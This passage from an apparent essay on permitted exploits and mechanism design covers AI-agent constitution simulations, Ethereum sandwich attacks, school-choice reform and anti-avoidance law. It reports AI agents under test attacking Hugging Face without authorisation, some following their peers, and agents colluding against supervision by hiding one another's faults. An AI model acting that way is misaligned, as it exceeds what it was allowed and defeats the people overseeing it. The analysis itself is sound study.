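The difference matters because refusing trades works against literalists that multiply, but does little to stop a model from rewriting the rules of restrained farms. The norm enforcer constitution has ten possible slots, three of which hold principles about sharing and trading. Random rewriting alone would remove one of these three from seven or eight of the 100 farms in the first round. At that rate, a third of the population could lose one within six rounds if selection didn't remove those farms. The mathematical model assumes very rare mutations, so it is a poor guide to a population that changes this fast.

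### Whether restraint that lapses still counts

When pragmatic enforcers are a minority, they do exactly what literalists do. With the thresholds in the numerical example, humans get nothing even when 84% of farms are pragmatic.

Chassang argues that a principle doesn't become meaningless because its application depends on survival. The chances of recovery support his argument, since a type that has died out gives humans nothing either. A pragmatic enforcer would also share with others of its kind, unlike a literalist, which keeps its beer even when everyone else shares.

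However, the people harmed have done nothing to provoke it. DupocBot withholds restraint from a program that may be about to exploit it, whereas a pragmatic enforcer withholds beer from humans because other farms are selfish. In Heath's terms, competitive pressure may excuse this, but only if the enforcers are likely to recover and then resume giving. A factory owner who promises to stop polluting once 85% of her rivals do the same may never have to stop. Her promise seems more like a commitment to future restraint than restraint itself. The pragmatic constitution in the simulation can more fairly be called restraint, because it instructed farms to send humans 30% even when their partners had no commitment to share.

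Agents that adjust to their peers can also copy their misconduct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Chassang quotes the agents' written reasoning, in which some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to join in, while others judged it unethical and declined. The attack was unauthorised, so it wasn't a permitted exploit. Still, an agent that joins in because its peers are doing so has made its restraint depend on how many others show it, and has no rule for when to resume it.

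### Small deviations

The farms in Chassang's mathematical model either share a fixed amount or keep everything, but in his simulation commitments usually weakened gradually. The enforcers' rules allowed this, because a farm that committed to sending 40% met their requirement even though they sent 50% themselves. That farm could invest 60% of its beer while the enforcers invested 50%, so it could expand 20% faster than they did without losing any partners.

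*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how much damage small deviations can do. In its model, firms own machines that produce consumer goods and copies of themselves. A machine's program determines how many copies it makes before it starts making consumer goods. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. A program that makes more copies can spread, but it leaves fewer consumer goods for people.

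If buyers can read machines' programs perfectly, market prices can keep out machines that copy themselves too much. Buyers pay nothing for these machines, so no firm gains by paying for the electricity needed to make extra copies.

The result is different if buyers see only an inexact count of the copies a machine has made. Suppose the count can be wrong by up to 0.1 either way, and the probability of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies produces a count outside the normal range only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, its descendants multiply by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation always succeeds in this way, however accurate the count. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, leaving people nothing to consume.

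This depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would fall outside the normal range 5% of the time. If buyers destroyed the copies they caught, the number of its descendants would fall by about 4% per generation. Buyers in the model also pay the same price for every machine within the normal range, although a count near the top should make them somewhat suspicious. The model is good reason to worry about gradual drift, but it doesn't prove that every imperfect inspection fails.

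In Ely and Szentes's economy, people still buy the machines and control the electricity, while in Chassang's they have no control after writing the first constitutions. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish AI systems when people with foresight choose which ones to keep, because people can select for traits such as obedience. It accepts that systems that reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous. Ely and Szentes's result shows a limit to human selection. Their buyers have every reason to avoid machines that copy themselves too much, and fail only because they can't recognise them.

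### When refusal is possible

Many mechanisms don't let participants choose whom they deal with. A family can't keep strategists out of its school district's lottery, and a bidder can't choose who else enters an auction. The shopkeeper who parks ten minutes away can't stop trading with her neighbour, because they don't trade. In such cases, perhaps only the mechanism's designer can exclude anyone.

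Refusal also works only if the other agent needs the deal. Chassang's farms can't brew beer without both crops, but a literalist that grew both could ignore any boycott. He acknowledges that his approach can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. He thinks a market with only a few suppliers of language models need not have this problem, because many separate agents can run on the same model and follow different constitutions.

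Trade between countries comes closer to meeting these conditions. Chassang compares his enforcers to *climate clubs*, groups of countries that make access to trade depend on cutting emissions. A country can restrict trade with another, and few countries can do without foreign markets. But each restriction also harms the country that imposes it, just as norm enforcement left the farms with less beer.

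Joint refusal can also protect rules that benefit nobody. Chassang's proof that norm enforcers resist newcomers does not depend on their beer going to humans. Farms that poured half their beer down the drain, and refused to trade with any farm that didn't, would be just as stable. Firms that agree to shun a competitor may therefore be defending the purpose of a market or only their own customs, and we can't tell which from the stability of their agreement.

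## Declared restraint in a live market: the ordering of Ethereum transactions

People who trade on Ethereum, a public blockchain, lose money to a permitted exploit called a sandwich attack. The company bloXroute once offered a channel that excluded these attacks. Operators of the computers that add transactions to the blockchain could declare their restraint by signing those computers up. Nearly all the computers signed up for this channel were also signed up for others.

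### Who decides the order

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that grows one block at a time. On Ethereum, computers called *validators* add the blocks. Their owners must lock up a deposit, or *stake*. Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator to propose the next block, and that proposer may include any valid transactions in any order. The order is worth money because each trade changes the price for the next trader.

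Few validators work out the most profitable order themselves. Most sell the job through MEV-Boost, a program from the developer Flashbots. (MEV stands for *maximal extractable value*, the income available from choosing and ordering transactions.) A sale works as follows:

1. Users' transactions wait in a public queue, the *mempool*, unless users send them privately.
2. Traders called *searchers* run bots that look for opportunities in the queue. They send groups of transactions, in a fixed order, to *builders*.
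3. Builders assemble whole blocks and offer the proposer a payment for using theirs.
4. A *relay* holds each block and shows the proposer the payment but not the contents.
5. The proposer signs the highest offer, and the relay releases the block.

The secrecy protects builders and searchers, because a proposer who could read a block before committing to it could take the profitable trades for itself. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum decentralization takes hit as Blocknative discontinues its relayer* (2023), 93% of blocks over two weeks in September 2023 came through MEV-Boost. The main relays charged nothing.

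### A sandwich attack

Many Ethereum trades are made with a *pool*, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price by a formula. Suppose a pool charges no fee, holds 1,000 units each of currencies A and B, and keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. If a trader pays in 50 B, the pool holds 1,050 B, so its A must fall to 1,000,000/1,050, or 952.4. The trader receives the 47.6 A that the pool gives up.

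A searcher who sees her order in the mempool can place one trade before it and another after it.

| | Pays in | Receives | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker buys A** | 50 B | 47.62 A | 952.38 A, 1,050 B |
| **Victim buys A** | 50 B | 43.29 A | 909.09 A, 1,100 B |
| **Attacker sells A** | 47.62 A | 54.75 B | 956.71 A, 1,045.25 B |

The attack leaves the attacker with 4.75 more B, the victim with 4.33 less A, and the pool with 4.33 more A and 4.75 less B than each would have had without it. In effect, the attacker has taken 4.33 A from the victim and sold it to the pool for 4.75 B.

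Traders can limit this loss by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the victim insists on at least 47 A, the attacker can spend only about 6.7 B before her trade and earns about 0.68 B. But a strict minimum also makes her trade fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

Other kinds of reordering don't change the price the trader gets. For example, a searcher may trade just after a large order to bring the pool's price back in line with prices elsewhere. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes *order-flow auctions*, in which searchers bid for the right to trade after an order and the trader gets part of the proceeds. These auctions reject bids to sandwich the trader, however high.

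A validator that refuses blocks containing sandwich attacks gives up income, and the benefit goes to traders rather than to other validators. Validators are therefore in much the same position as Chassang's farms, which gained nothing from one another's generosity to humans.

### The Ethical relay

bloXroute ran several relays, one of which it named Ethical. Lido, a service that stakes its users' money through many validators, listed this relay with the note "toxic mev filtered out", and by August 2023 had marked it as closed. bloXroute gave its reason in *Lido on Ethereum*, a thread on Lido's forum. Over 99% of the relay's registered validators had also registered with other relays, "losing the purpose of the relay".

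MEV-Boost collects offers from every relay a validator uses and picks the highest. Suppose a builder can offer 100 for an ordinary block and 104 for one with a sandwich. The Ethical relay passes on the offer of 100, another relay passes on the 104, and the validator takes the 104. The validator uses the Ethical relay's block only when nobody offers more, which usually means that no sandwich was worth adding, so registering with the Ethical relay does little to protect traders.

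Registering with the Ethical relay was free, and one more offer could only help a validator. A literalist had as much reason to register as a validator that objected to sandwich attacks, so registration was not evidence of restraint. It was even easier to copy than the secret handshake. But no deception was involved. bloXroute could see validators' registrations with other relays, and these broke no promise, because registering with the Ethical relay had never obliged a validator to refuse other offers.

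The motives of the validators' owners are harder to determine. Some presumably wanted the higher payments. Others may have worried that a single relay could fail and leave them without a builder's block to propose, or may have signed up to every relay on a recommended list without thinking about sandwich attacks. The 99% figure also counts validators, not blocks, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the relay prevented.

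The Ethical relay may also have closed partly for financial reasons. Blocknative, another operator, shut its relay in September 2023 because running it without fees no longer made economic sense. bloXroute later closed its Max-Profit relay too, according to *Lido on Ethereum*. The Ethical relay is therefore good evidence that a declaration without exclusivity doesn't restrain anyone, mainly because the way MEV-Boost chooses blocks explains why. But we can't infer much from it about how many validators would have accepted a declaration that did bind them.

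A bloXroute relay that screened out addresses under United States sanctions lasted longer than the Ethical relay. Lido's *bloXroute Regulated (Mainnet)* still listed it in October 2024. Fear of the law may give some validators a reason to use only relays of this kind, whereas they faced no legal threat for not using the Ethical relay. The listing doesn't show how many validators used only the sanctions-screening relay.

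### What would have made the declaration binding

A validator that wanted to keep sandwich attacks out of its blocks would have had to reject every unfiltered block, even one that paid more. bloXroute could have required this by dropping validators that also used other relays, but that would have removed almost all of its validators, and being dropped would have done them very little harm.

Validators could instead have put up a deposit and agreed to forfeit it if they signed a block containing a sandwich. Blocks are public, so anyone could check them, but attacks are not always easy to recognise. Heimbach and colleagues studied attacks on privately sent Ethereum transactions and found that only 0.25% had the attacker's trades directly on either side of a single victim. Depending on the period, 40% to 47% were spread over more than one block, so a filter that examines one block at a time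 would miss them.

Traders could also have rewarded committed validators by sending orders only to them, much as norm enforcers trade only with one another. But if one validator in a hundred had made the commitment, a trader would have waited 100 turns on average, or 20 minutes, for a committed validator to propose a block. Prices can change a great deal in that time, so few traders would have waited, and the first validators to commit would have earned little from doing so.

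Validators that use only certain relays have some influence over builders. BuilderNet, a network of block builders that share their transactions, announced in *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings* that it would favour fast relays and limit the share of its offers going to relays whose operators also build blocks. It planned to cap Flashbots' relay at 10%. Later it raised the share going to that relay and two others, partly because some validators used only selected relays and it was missing their turns to propose blocks. This pressure was similar to the pressure on those who promise to refrain from an exploit, though BuilderNet's limits were not such a promise. Validators that used only selected relays could withhold their turns from builders that didn't use those relays, but the Ethical relay's validators could not do so once they accepted offers from everyone.

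### A trap for sandwich bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million at the expense of sandwich bots. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* (2026) describes how they placed eight bait orders in the mempool shortly before their own validator's turn to propose a block. Bots prepared to sandwich the orders, and a builder put the bots' trades in a block. The brothers then exploited a flaw in a relay to see the block's contents without validly committing to publish it unchanged. They proposed a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with large sales of their own. The bots paid inflated prices for tokens that turned out to be almost worthless.

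A sandwich is safe for the attacker only if nobody changes the order of the trades. The bots, which showed no restraint towards traders, were relying on the proposer to respect the purpose of MEV-Boost. If such traps had remained possible, exploiters might have harmed each other enough to limit their numbers, as hawks do in the hawk-dove game. But Flashbots patched the flaw, within 24 hours according to DL News, and the patch protected sandwich bots as well as honest builders.

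United States prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024. A three-week trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, as Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported, and prosecutors asked for a retrial. Judge Jessica Clarke instead acquitted both men on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

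Fraud requires a deception that matters to the victim's decision, and Clarke found none. The bait orders contained no promise to the bots. The brothers did send the relay a faulty signature, but the relay never checked the faulty parts, so they did not affect what it did. Prosecutors had argued at an earlier hearing that although MEV-Boost had no terms of service, its specifications stated that it was meant to stop validators from altering blocks. Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of that design, as Protos' *Code is Law* (2026) quotes her, but held that this did not make it fraud. She described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

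Her ruling suggests that participants in a mechanism like this one cannot count on fraud law to protect the mechanism's purpose when nobody has told a material lie. It does not decide whether the brothers acted morally or broke some other law.

The brothers' scheme was only partly a permitted exploit. Ethereum forbids a validator to sign two blocks for the same turn, so doing this was closer to a deliberate foul. The network expelled their validator and fined it about 1 ETH, the network's currency, then worth less than $2,000. That penalty was far too small to deter anyone who stood to gain $25 million.

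### How common sandwich attacks are

Most traders on Ethereum no longer leave their orders in public view. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on Flashbots' forum, reports that 85% of trades on decentralised exchanges, and 95% of the volume, go through private channels.

The post also examines a public dashboard that put sandwich bots' profits at $4.75 million over 30 days in early 2026. Three trades in obscure tokens accounted for $4.70 million of this, but the bots had made almost nothing on them. In one, the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million for a user who had spent $1.44. Correcting these three trades lowers the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1, and the average loss per victim's trade from about $98 to $22. Losses come to about 37 cents for every $10,000 traded on Ethereum's exchanges. Flashbots itself runs a private channel, so it has an interest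 in how safe the market looks, but the post sets out the individual trades for others to check.

The dashboard's totals and averages imply about 60,000 sandwich attacks in those 30 days, so sandwiching is still frequent. The bots spent $1.40 million on network fees and payments to builders and validators, which is about 97% of what they took in after the correction. Competition thus leads the bots to pass on most of their proceeds, and part of that money reaches the validators that choose the blocks. A validator that refused blocks containing sandwich attacks would give up its share.

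Private channels reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 2,932 attacks on privately sent transactions in the last two months of 2024, with losses of about $409,000. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 such attacks between July 2023 and June 2026, all by seven bots, which kept about $255,000 after fees. The two studies use different methods, and the second counts only bots with at least 100 attacks, so it misses occasional attackers.

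They trace some of these attacks to order-flow auctions, which have to reveal some information about an order before searchers can bid on it. The operator's promise to reject sandwich bids doesn't prevent a searcher from using that information elsewhere. Private transactions also become public if the network discards a block after its proposer has broadcast it, and this exposure led to another 2,576 attacks.

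The absence of attacks doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is refraining from them. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots on two other blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad, even though these blockchains have protections similar to those of Base and Solana, where attacks do occur. They caution that such counts measure only what attackers do today, not everything they could do.

### Excluding validators on Solana

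Sandwiching has been far more profitable on Solana, a faster blockchain. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28.0 million attacks there over the same three years, with profits of about $345 million after fees. Solana has no public mempool. Users' software sends orders straight to validators whose turn to produce a block is coming up, so a dishonest validator can see them early.

Solana's validators rely on stake that other people delegate to them. A validator with more stake gets more turns to propose blocks and earns more, so delegators can punish a validator by withdrawing their stake. Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’* (2025) describes several attempts to do this. In 2024, the Solana Foundation removed suspected attackers from its delegation programme. Jito, which runs a large stake pool, also voted to blacklist them. The attacks continued, and another pool, Marinade, became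 the attackers' main source of stake until it too began to penalise them. As with the relays, it had limited effect when some suppliers refused attackers but others still accepted everyone.

Validators seem to have become less important to the attacks since then. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the share of attacks that took place during the turns of validators with unusually many attacks fell from 50% to 2%. Max Resnick, an economist at Anza, which develops Solana's software, credits the decline in sandwiching to better code rather than blacklists, since a banned validator can return under another name. In 2024, users' software sent each order to many validators to improve the chance that one would include it. Orders now go to fewer validators, so attackers with 10% of the stake see only about 10% of orders.

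These changes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Better targeting explains why dishonest validators see fewer orders, but they still see those sent for their own turns and could attack them, so the remaining attacks should cluster in those turns. They no longer do, which suggests that exclusion helped or that attackers found a better source of information. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because from 2025 the victims were increasingly concentrated among users of particular applications. Wallets and trading bots handle an order before any validator receives it, and withdrawing stake from validators does not stop a leak at that stage.

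## What the designer of a mechanism can do

The designer can change the rules, whereas participants who retaliate against a literalist, or refuse to deal with it, leave the exploit in place for the next literalist. The most thorough change is to redesign the mechanism so that the exploit no longer gives an advantage, as several school systems have done.

### Removing the exploit

In 2005, the Boston School Committee voted to replace the Boston mechanism for assigning students to schools with deferred acceptance, under which no family gains by misreporting its preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who advised the city, first met its officials in October 2003, after a newspaper reported the old mechanism's flaws. The officials were open to the idea that families gamed their lists, but wanted evidence from Boston's own records. Featherstone and Niederle quote the superintendent, Thomas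 Payzant, who said that the new method "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. Honest rankings would also give the city better information about which schools families want.

In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) describe two reforms that, as far as they know, happened without economists' guidance. In one of them, England's national admissions code banned "first preference first" rules across more than 150 local authorities in 2007. These rules put children who ranked a school first ahead of children who ranked it lower. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, said the old system "forces many parents to play an 'admissions game' with their children's future".

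Chicago changed its rule more abruptly, partway through admissions in 2009. Over 14,000 students had applied for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools. The district used a version of the Boston mechanism in which test scores set the priorities and only four choices counted. Before announcing the results, officials noticed that students with high scores were missing out because of the order in which they had listed the schools. The district threw out the results and asked everyone to rank the schools again under a new rule.

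The new rule takes students in order of their scores and gives each one her favourite among the listed schools that still have places. Ranking schools honestly would always be best if students could list all nine, but the district still counted only four. A student who would qualify only for her fifth choice gets no place if she lists her true top four, so she does better to replace one of them with her fifth choice. The district's letter recommended honest rankings, but also advised families to identify schools where they had "a reasonable chance of acceptance".

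Pathak and Sönmez explain why a district might exchange one manipulable mechanism for another. They call a mechanism *vulnerable* under a set of preferences if some student could gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest. One mechanism is *more manipulable* than another if it is vulnerable wherever the other is, and in at least one other case. By this test, Chicago's old mechanism was more manipulable than its new one. Deferred acceptance also becomes less manipulable as students are allowed to list more schools. Chicago raised its limit to six choices the year after it changed mechanisms, and Ghana's secondary schools went from three to six in two steps. But the test ignores how much a student gains, so a less manipulable mechanism may still reward gaming heavily in the cases where it is vulnerable.

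A reform that removes an exploit for one group can increase another group's opportunities to exploit the rules. In the American programme that matches new doctors with hospitals, each side ranks the other. Before 1998, both sides could sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. The programme then adopted an algorithm under which doctors cannot. Pathak and Sönmez prove that any hospital that could gain by misreporting under some other stable mechanism can also do so under the new one. Boston's school assignment system avoided this problem because the city sets each school's priorities, but New York's school principals can report their preferences over students strategically.

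Participants also have to know that an exploit has been removed. Seattle switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 1999, but explained the change so poorly that the school board's president, asked under oath, could not say how the new mechanism worked. In 2007, a parent obtained the computer code and confirmed that the district was using deferred acceptance. Seattle returned to the Boston mechanism in 2009. One committee member suggested to Pathak and Sönmez that free choice had encouraged students to travel further, and that more cautious rankings would reduce transport costs.

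### What honesty can cost

A strategy-proof mechanism may give students worse places than a manipulable one would if everybody were honest. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and each school ranks applicants by its own lottery.

| | Preferences | Place at X | Place at Y | Deferred acceptance | Boston mechanism, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ida** | X, Y, Z | Third | First | Y | Z |
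| **Joe** | Y, X, Z | First | Second | X | Y |
| **Kim** | X, Y, Z | Second | Third | Z | X |

Under deferred acceptance, Kim displaces Ida at X, Ida displaces Joe at Y, and Joe then displaces Kim at X. Nobody gets a first choice, and Ida and Joe would both like to swap. Under the Boston mechanism, Kim and Joe get their first choices and Ida gets her third. Ida could have done better by ranking Y first, but she couldn't have known that if the lottery took place after she submitted her list.

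Featherstone and Niederle found such a difference in the part of their experiment where honesty was an equilibrium under both mechanisms. The Boston mechanism gave participants better results. For every rank, the share of participants who got a school of that rank or higher was at least as large as under the other mechanism. A designer can therefore sometimes protect honest agents without making honesty best in every case. But the designer has to know roughly what participants want and adjust the mechanism accordingly. If most families came to want the same few schools, the exploit would again benefit those who used it. Featherstone and Niederle stress that their result doesn't make the Boston mechanism a good choice in most settings.

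People also misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain from it. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, cite a survey of experiments with deferred acceptance in which 55% to 85% of participants told the truth. Their own experiment used *random serial dictatorship*, which works like Chicago's new rule with a lottery in place of test scores. Participants ranked five real objects, including a backpack and a packet of pens, and took one home. Only about 40% ranked them truthfully, and neither the rate of truthful ranking nor the participants' welfare differed from that under the Boston mechanism.

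Some of these people may not have been making mistakes. Before the ranking, Kloosterman and Troyan asked participants what each object was worth to them, and they later asked again about the object each participant received. Under random serial dictatorship, the stated value rose by an average of $2.87 for those who got their first choice and fell by an average of $0.69 for those who got their fifth. If people enjoy getting something they ranked highly, they have a reason to rank an easily won object first, and the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof for them. The pattern was much weaker under the Boston mechanism, so the evidence is mixed.

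Misreporting matters more for welfare than for whether restraint survives. Under deferred acceptance, a family with ordinary preferences can lose by misreporting them but can never gain, so selection doesn't favour strategists even if many families rank badly.

### Patching exploits as they appear

A designer who cannot foresee every exploit can close each one after somebody uses it. In a simple model, literalists have their usual advantage of 1 over agents that always refrain while an exploit is open. Once the designer closes it, both types make the same moves and earn 2. Restrained agents immediately stop losing population share, but they do not regain what they lost, because replicator dynamics changes shares only when payoffs differ.

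If literalists start at 1% and each exploit stays open for two units of time, their share grows as follows:

| Exploits opened and closed | Literalists' share |
|---|---|
| **1** | 7% |
| **2** | 36% |
| **3** | 80% |
| **4** | 97% |

A long quiet period between exploits makes no difference to these figures. It only postpones the next increase.

Restrained agents can recover if literalists have to pay for their readiness to exploit. Suppose a literalist constantly searches the rules for gaps, which lowers its payoff by *k* at all times, and that an exploit is open a fraction *f* of the time. Its advantage is 1 − *k* while an exploit is open and −*k* otherwise, so on average it is

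f − k

Restraint lasts only if the search cost *k* is greater than *f*. If one exploit appears every ten units and stays open for two, *f* is 0.2. With *k* at 0.1, literalists have an average advantage of 0.1 and slowly take over. If the designer closes each exploit within half a unit, *f* falls to 0.05 and, with *k* unchanged, literalists decline.

Fast patching therefore limits the damage and can also help agents that keep to the spirit of the rules survive, provided that finding an exploit takes enough effort. A designer can also raise *k* by keeping the rules short, which leaves fewer gaps to find. But *k* is harder to keep high if literalists can wait for someone else to find an exploit and then copy it, since copying may take almost no effort. If *k* is near zero, literalists still displace the other agents, and patching only delays this.

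### Reversing exploits under a purpose clause

A patch lets literalists keep what they have already taken. A *purpose clause* lets a judge undo a move that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if no other rule forbids it. Such a move is then no longer strictly a permitted exploit, although participants may not know whether a move is permitted until the judge decides. The umpire who called out Reddy Mack's team-mate in 1887 did much the same without a purpose clause. In the sandwich-bot case, Judge Clarke noted that Ethereum had no terms of use.

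Many countries have a purpose clause in their tax law, known as a *general anti-avoidance rule*. Canada's 1988 rule lets the authorities deny a tax saving that misuses or abuses the provisions a taxpayer relied on. Britain adopted its rule in 2013 to cover arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Before applying the rule, the British tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion.

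To deter exploits, a judge has to distinguish literalists from restrained agents well enough. Let *q* be the chance that a literalist is penalised for an exploit, *e* the chance that a restrained agent is penalised by mistake, and *L* everything a penalised agent loses, including any gain it has to return. With the standard payoffs, using the exploit adds 1 and changes the expected penalty from *eL* to *qL*. Restraint pays if

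(q − e)L > 1

The table gives the penalty that *L* must exceed, and what a restrained agent would then lose through mistakes.

| Literalists penalised (q) | Restrained agents penalised (e) | L must exceed | Restrained agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 1% | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| **50%** | 5% | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| **30%** | 20% | 10 | 2 |

In the last row, mistakes cancel the full 2 that an agent earns from mutual restraint. If a judge penalises both types of agent equally often, no penalty, however large, deters anyone.

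Reversal alone is also too weak. If a literalist only has to return its gain, *L* is 1 and *q* − *e* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the literalist loses nothing by trying. Canada's rule worked roughly like this until 2024, when Parliament added a penalty of 25% of the tax saving. Britain has charged a penalty of up to 60% since 2016. If those were the only consequences, *q* − *e* would have to be above 0.8 in Canada and 0.625 in Britain. Advisers' fees, interest and bad publicity lower these thresholds, but a scheme with a fair chance of going unnoticed may still be worth trying.

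Britain's rule protects honest taxpayers because its wording exempts any scheme that some reasonable people would defend. That keeps *e* low but also lowers *q*. A broader clause would catch more schemes but lead to more mistakes, especially since people who agree on a rule's text often disagree about its purpose. It could also discourage fair moves that look unusual, a loss the formula leaves out.

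### Proof as a condition of entry

If the participants are programs, a designer could admit only those that come with a proof that they won't use the exploits. A program's owner has to find the proof, and the designer only has to check it, which is usually far easier. Computer scientists call a similar arrangement *proof-carrying code*.

When each DupocBot had to do its own inspections, which reduced its fitness, selection favoured programs that skipped them. Having the designer inspect every entrant would avoid this problem, because the designer doesn't compete with the participants and so selection can't remove the check. The simplest admissible program always refrains, and it is trivial to prove that it does. Unconditional restraint dies out among literalists, but it is safe where the check keeps them out.

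A valid proof is strong evidence, whoever found it. Duclaux and colleagues had AI models write most of their formal proofs and relied on software to check them. The work still took about two months and 159,000 lines, even though the programs they studied were only a few lines long and played a game with two moves.

The lack of a proof is much weaker evidence, because some restrained programs have no short proof. Suppose the designer accepts proofs of up to *k* characters, and an owner submits this program:

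```
if there is a proof, at most k characters long,
that I refrain when I meet my own copy:
    exploit
otherwise:
    refrain
```

If such a proof existed, the program would exploit its copy and the proof would be false, which a sound system rules out. So no such proof exists, and the program does not exploit its copy, though nobody can prove this within the limit. The example adapts an argument by Duclaux and colleagues. Few owners would write such a program on purpose, but ordinary programs can also be too complicated for a short proof that they behave well.

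Neural networks are the hardest case. An owner might place a short program between the network and the mechanism to block forbidden moves, and then prove only that the program works. The designer would still have to define those moves and would miss any exploit that nobody has foreseen. The program must also cover every route into the mechanism, which the Ethical relay's filter did not do.

### Choosing what participants can see

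A designer may prefer to let participants police one another, which requires them to know something about each other. But the same knowledge can help them cooperate against the designer. With this danger in mind, Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as a choice for the designer. When AI agents have to supervise one another, for instance, "refraining" means keeping quiet about one another's faults. They also mention the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

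In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would shop around. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They thought the most likely explanation was that each firm could now see whether its rivals were offering secret discounts, which made it easier to keep prices high.

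The theorem about undetectable deviations suggests that a designer can prevent collusion by making sure each participant can break an agreement without the others noticing. A buyer that keeps bids secret even after awarding the contract lets members of a bidding ring undercut one another safely. The drawback is that the public can't check the award either.

Reducing transparency slightly is a less reliable method, because the threshold for cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations depended on how cautious the programs were. A designer who doesn't know how cautious the agents are can't tell which side of the threshold they are on.

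The designer may do better to choose what kind of information participants have about one another instead of how much. Food companies could inspect one another's labels for misleading claims without seeing one another's discounts. Seeing labels helps them enforce restraint that benefits buyers, whereas seeing discounts helps them raise prices. This works only if the designer can reveal one without the other. Alternatively, the designer could observe the participants and hide them from one another, but would then have to detect and punish every exploit alone.

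### Designing for knaves

All these options assume that some participants will do whatever benefits them. David Hume recommended this assumption in an essay of the early 1740s, writing that when people design a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He did not believe that everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. The selection model gives his advice some support, because rules that depend on everyone's goodwill can fail once a single literalist arrives.

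The economist Samuel Bowles, in *The Moral Economy* (2016), replies that rules made for knaves can produce more knaves. His best-known example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt obliged to be on time apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy.

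This is a serious objection to weak penalties. If (*q* − *e*)*L* is below 1, a penalty doesn't deter literalists, and restrained people may come to see the exploit as acceptable for anyone willing to bear the penalty. The mechanism could then work worse than it would with no penalty. The objection is weaker against removing an exploit. Under deferred acceptance, nobody is accused or penalized, and honest parents can behave as they did before. The objection also doesn't apply directly to programs, because resentment of a rule can't change the code they run, though it may apply to the owners who choose those programs.

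Bowles still sees a use for incentives. He describes a small tax on plastic bags that Ireland introduced in 2002 after a publicity campaign. The tax cut their use by more than 90% within weeks, and people seem to have taken it as a reminder of a duty rather than as a price. The difference between Haifa and Ireland suggests that explaining a rule's purpose can matter as much as the size of the penalty, at least when the participants are people.

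### Who resists reform, and who helps it

People who profit from an exploit have reason to defend it, as Boston's West Zone parents did. In the patching model, each exploit also increases the number of literalists. If participants vote on the rules, a designer who waits may find that most voters now oppose reform.

Administrators can have reasons to keep a flawed mechanism. Kloosterman and Troyan spoke to school officials who preferred the Boston mechanism because it gives more students their stated first choice. That share is high partly because families avoid listing the schools they really want, and a report for the English government warned against reading it as a sign of greater satisfaction. The officials replied that parents dislike getting a school they ranked low, and the results for random serial dictatorship give their claim some support.

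Literalists can also help a designer by finding flaws in the rules. The West Zone parents, in advising their members, identified the mistake that Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for in Boston's records. The researchers' findings helped persuade the city to abandon the mechanism.

A designer can learn about exploits without letting people profit from using them, by rewarding people who report them. Software companies already pay such rewards, called *bug bounties*, for reports of security flaws. Rewarding reports would let restrained agents earn something from searching for exploits too, and would shorten the time each exploit stays open. The designer learns nothing from exploits that players keep secret, so Sirlin's advice to play to win and complain to the governing body helps only if players do complain.

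### Rules that evolve and rules that agents agree on

Designers of software systems can also have a computer search for good rules. Morales and colleagues built a system that watches simulated traffic, finds situations where cars might collide, and gives different cars different rules for them. Rules that work better spread to more cars. In their junction example, if everyone else gives way to the left, a driver gets an average payoff of 0.85 by doing the same, 0.7 by always stopping, and 0.5 by always going. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so it needs no enforcement. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such rule unless the designer adds punishment or exclusion.

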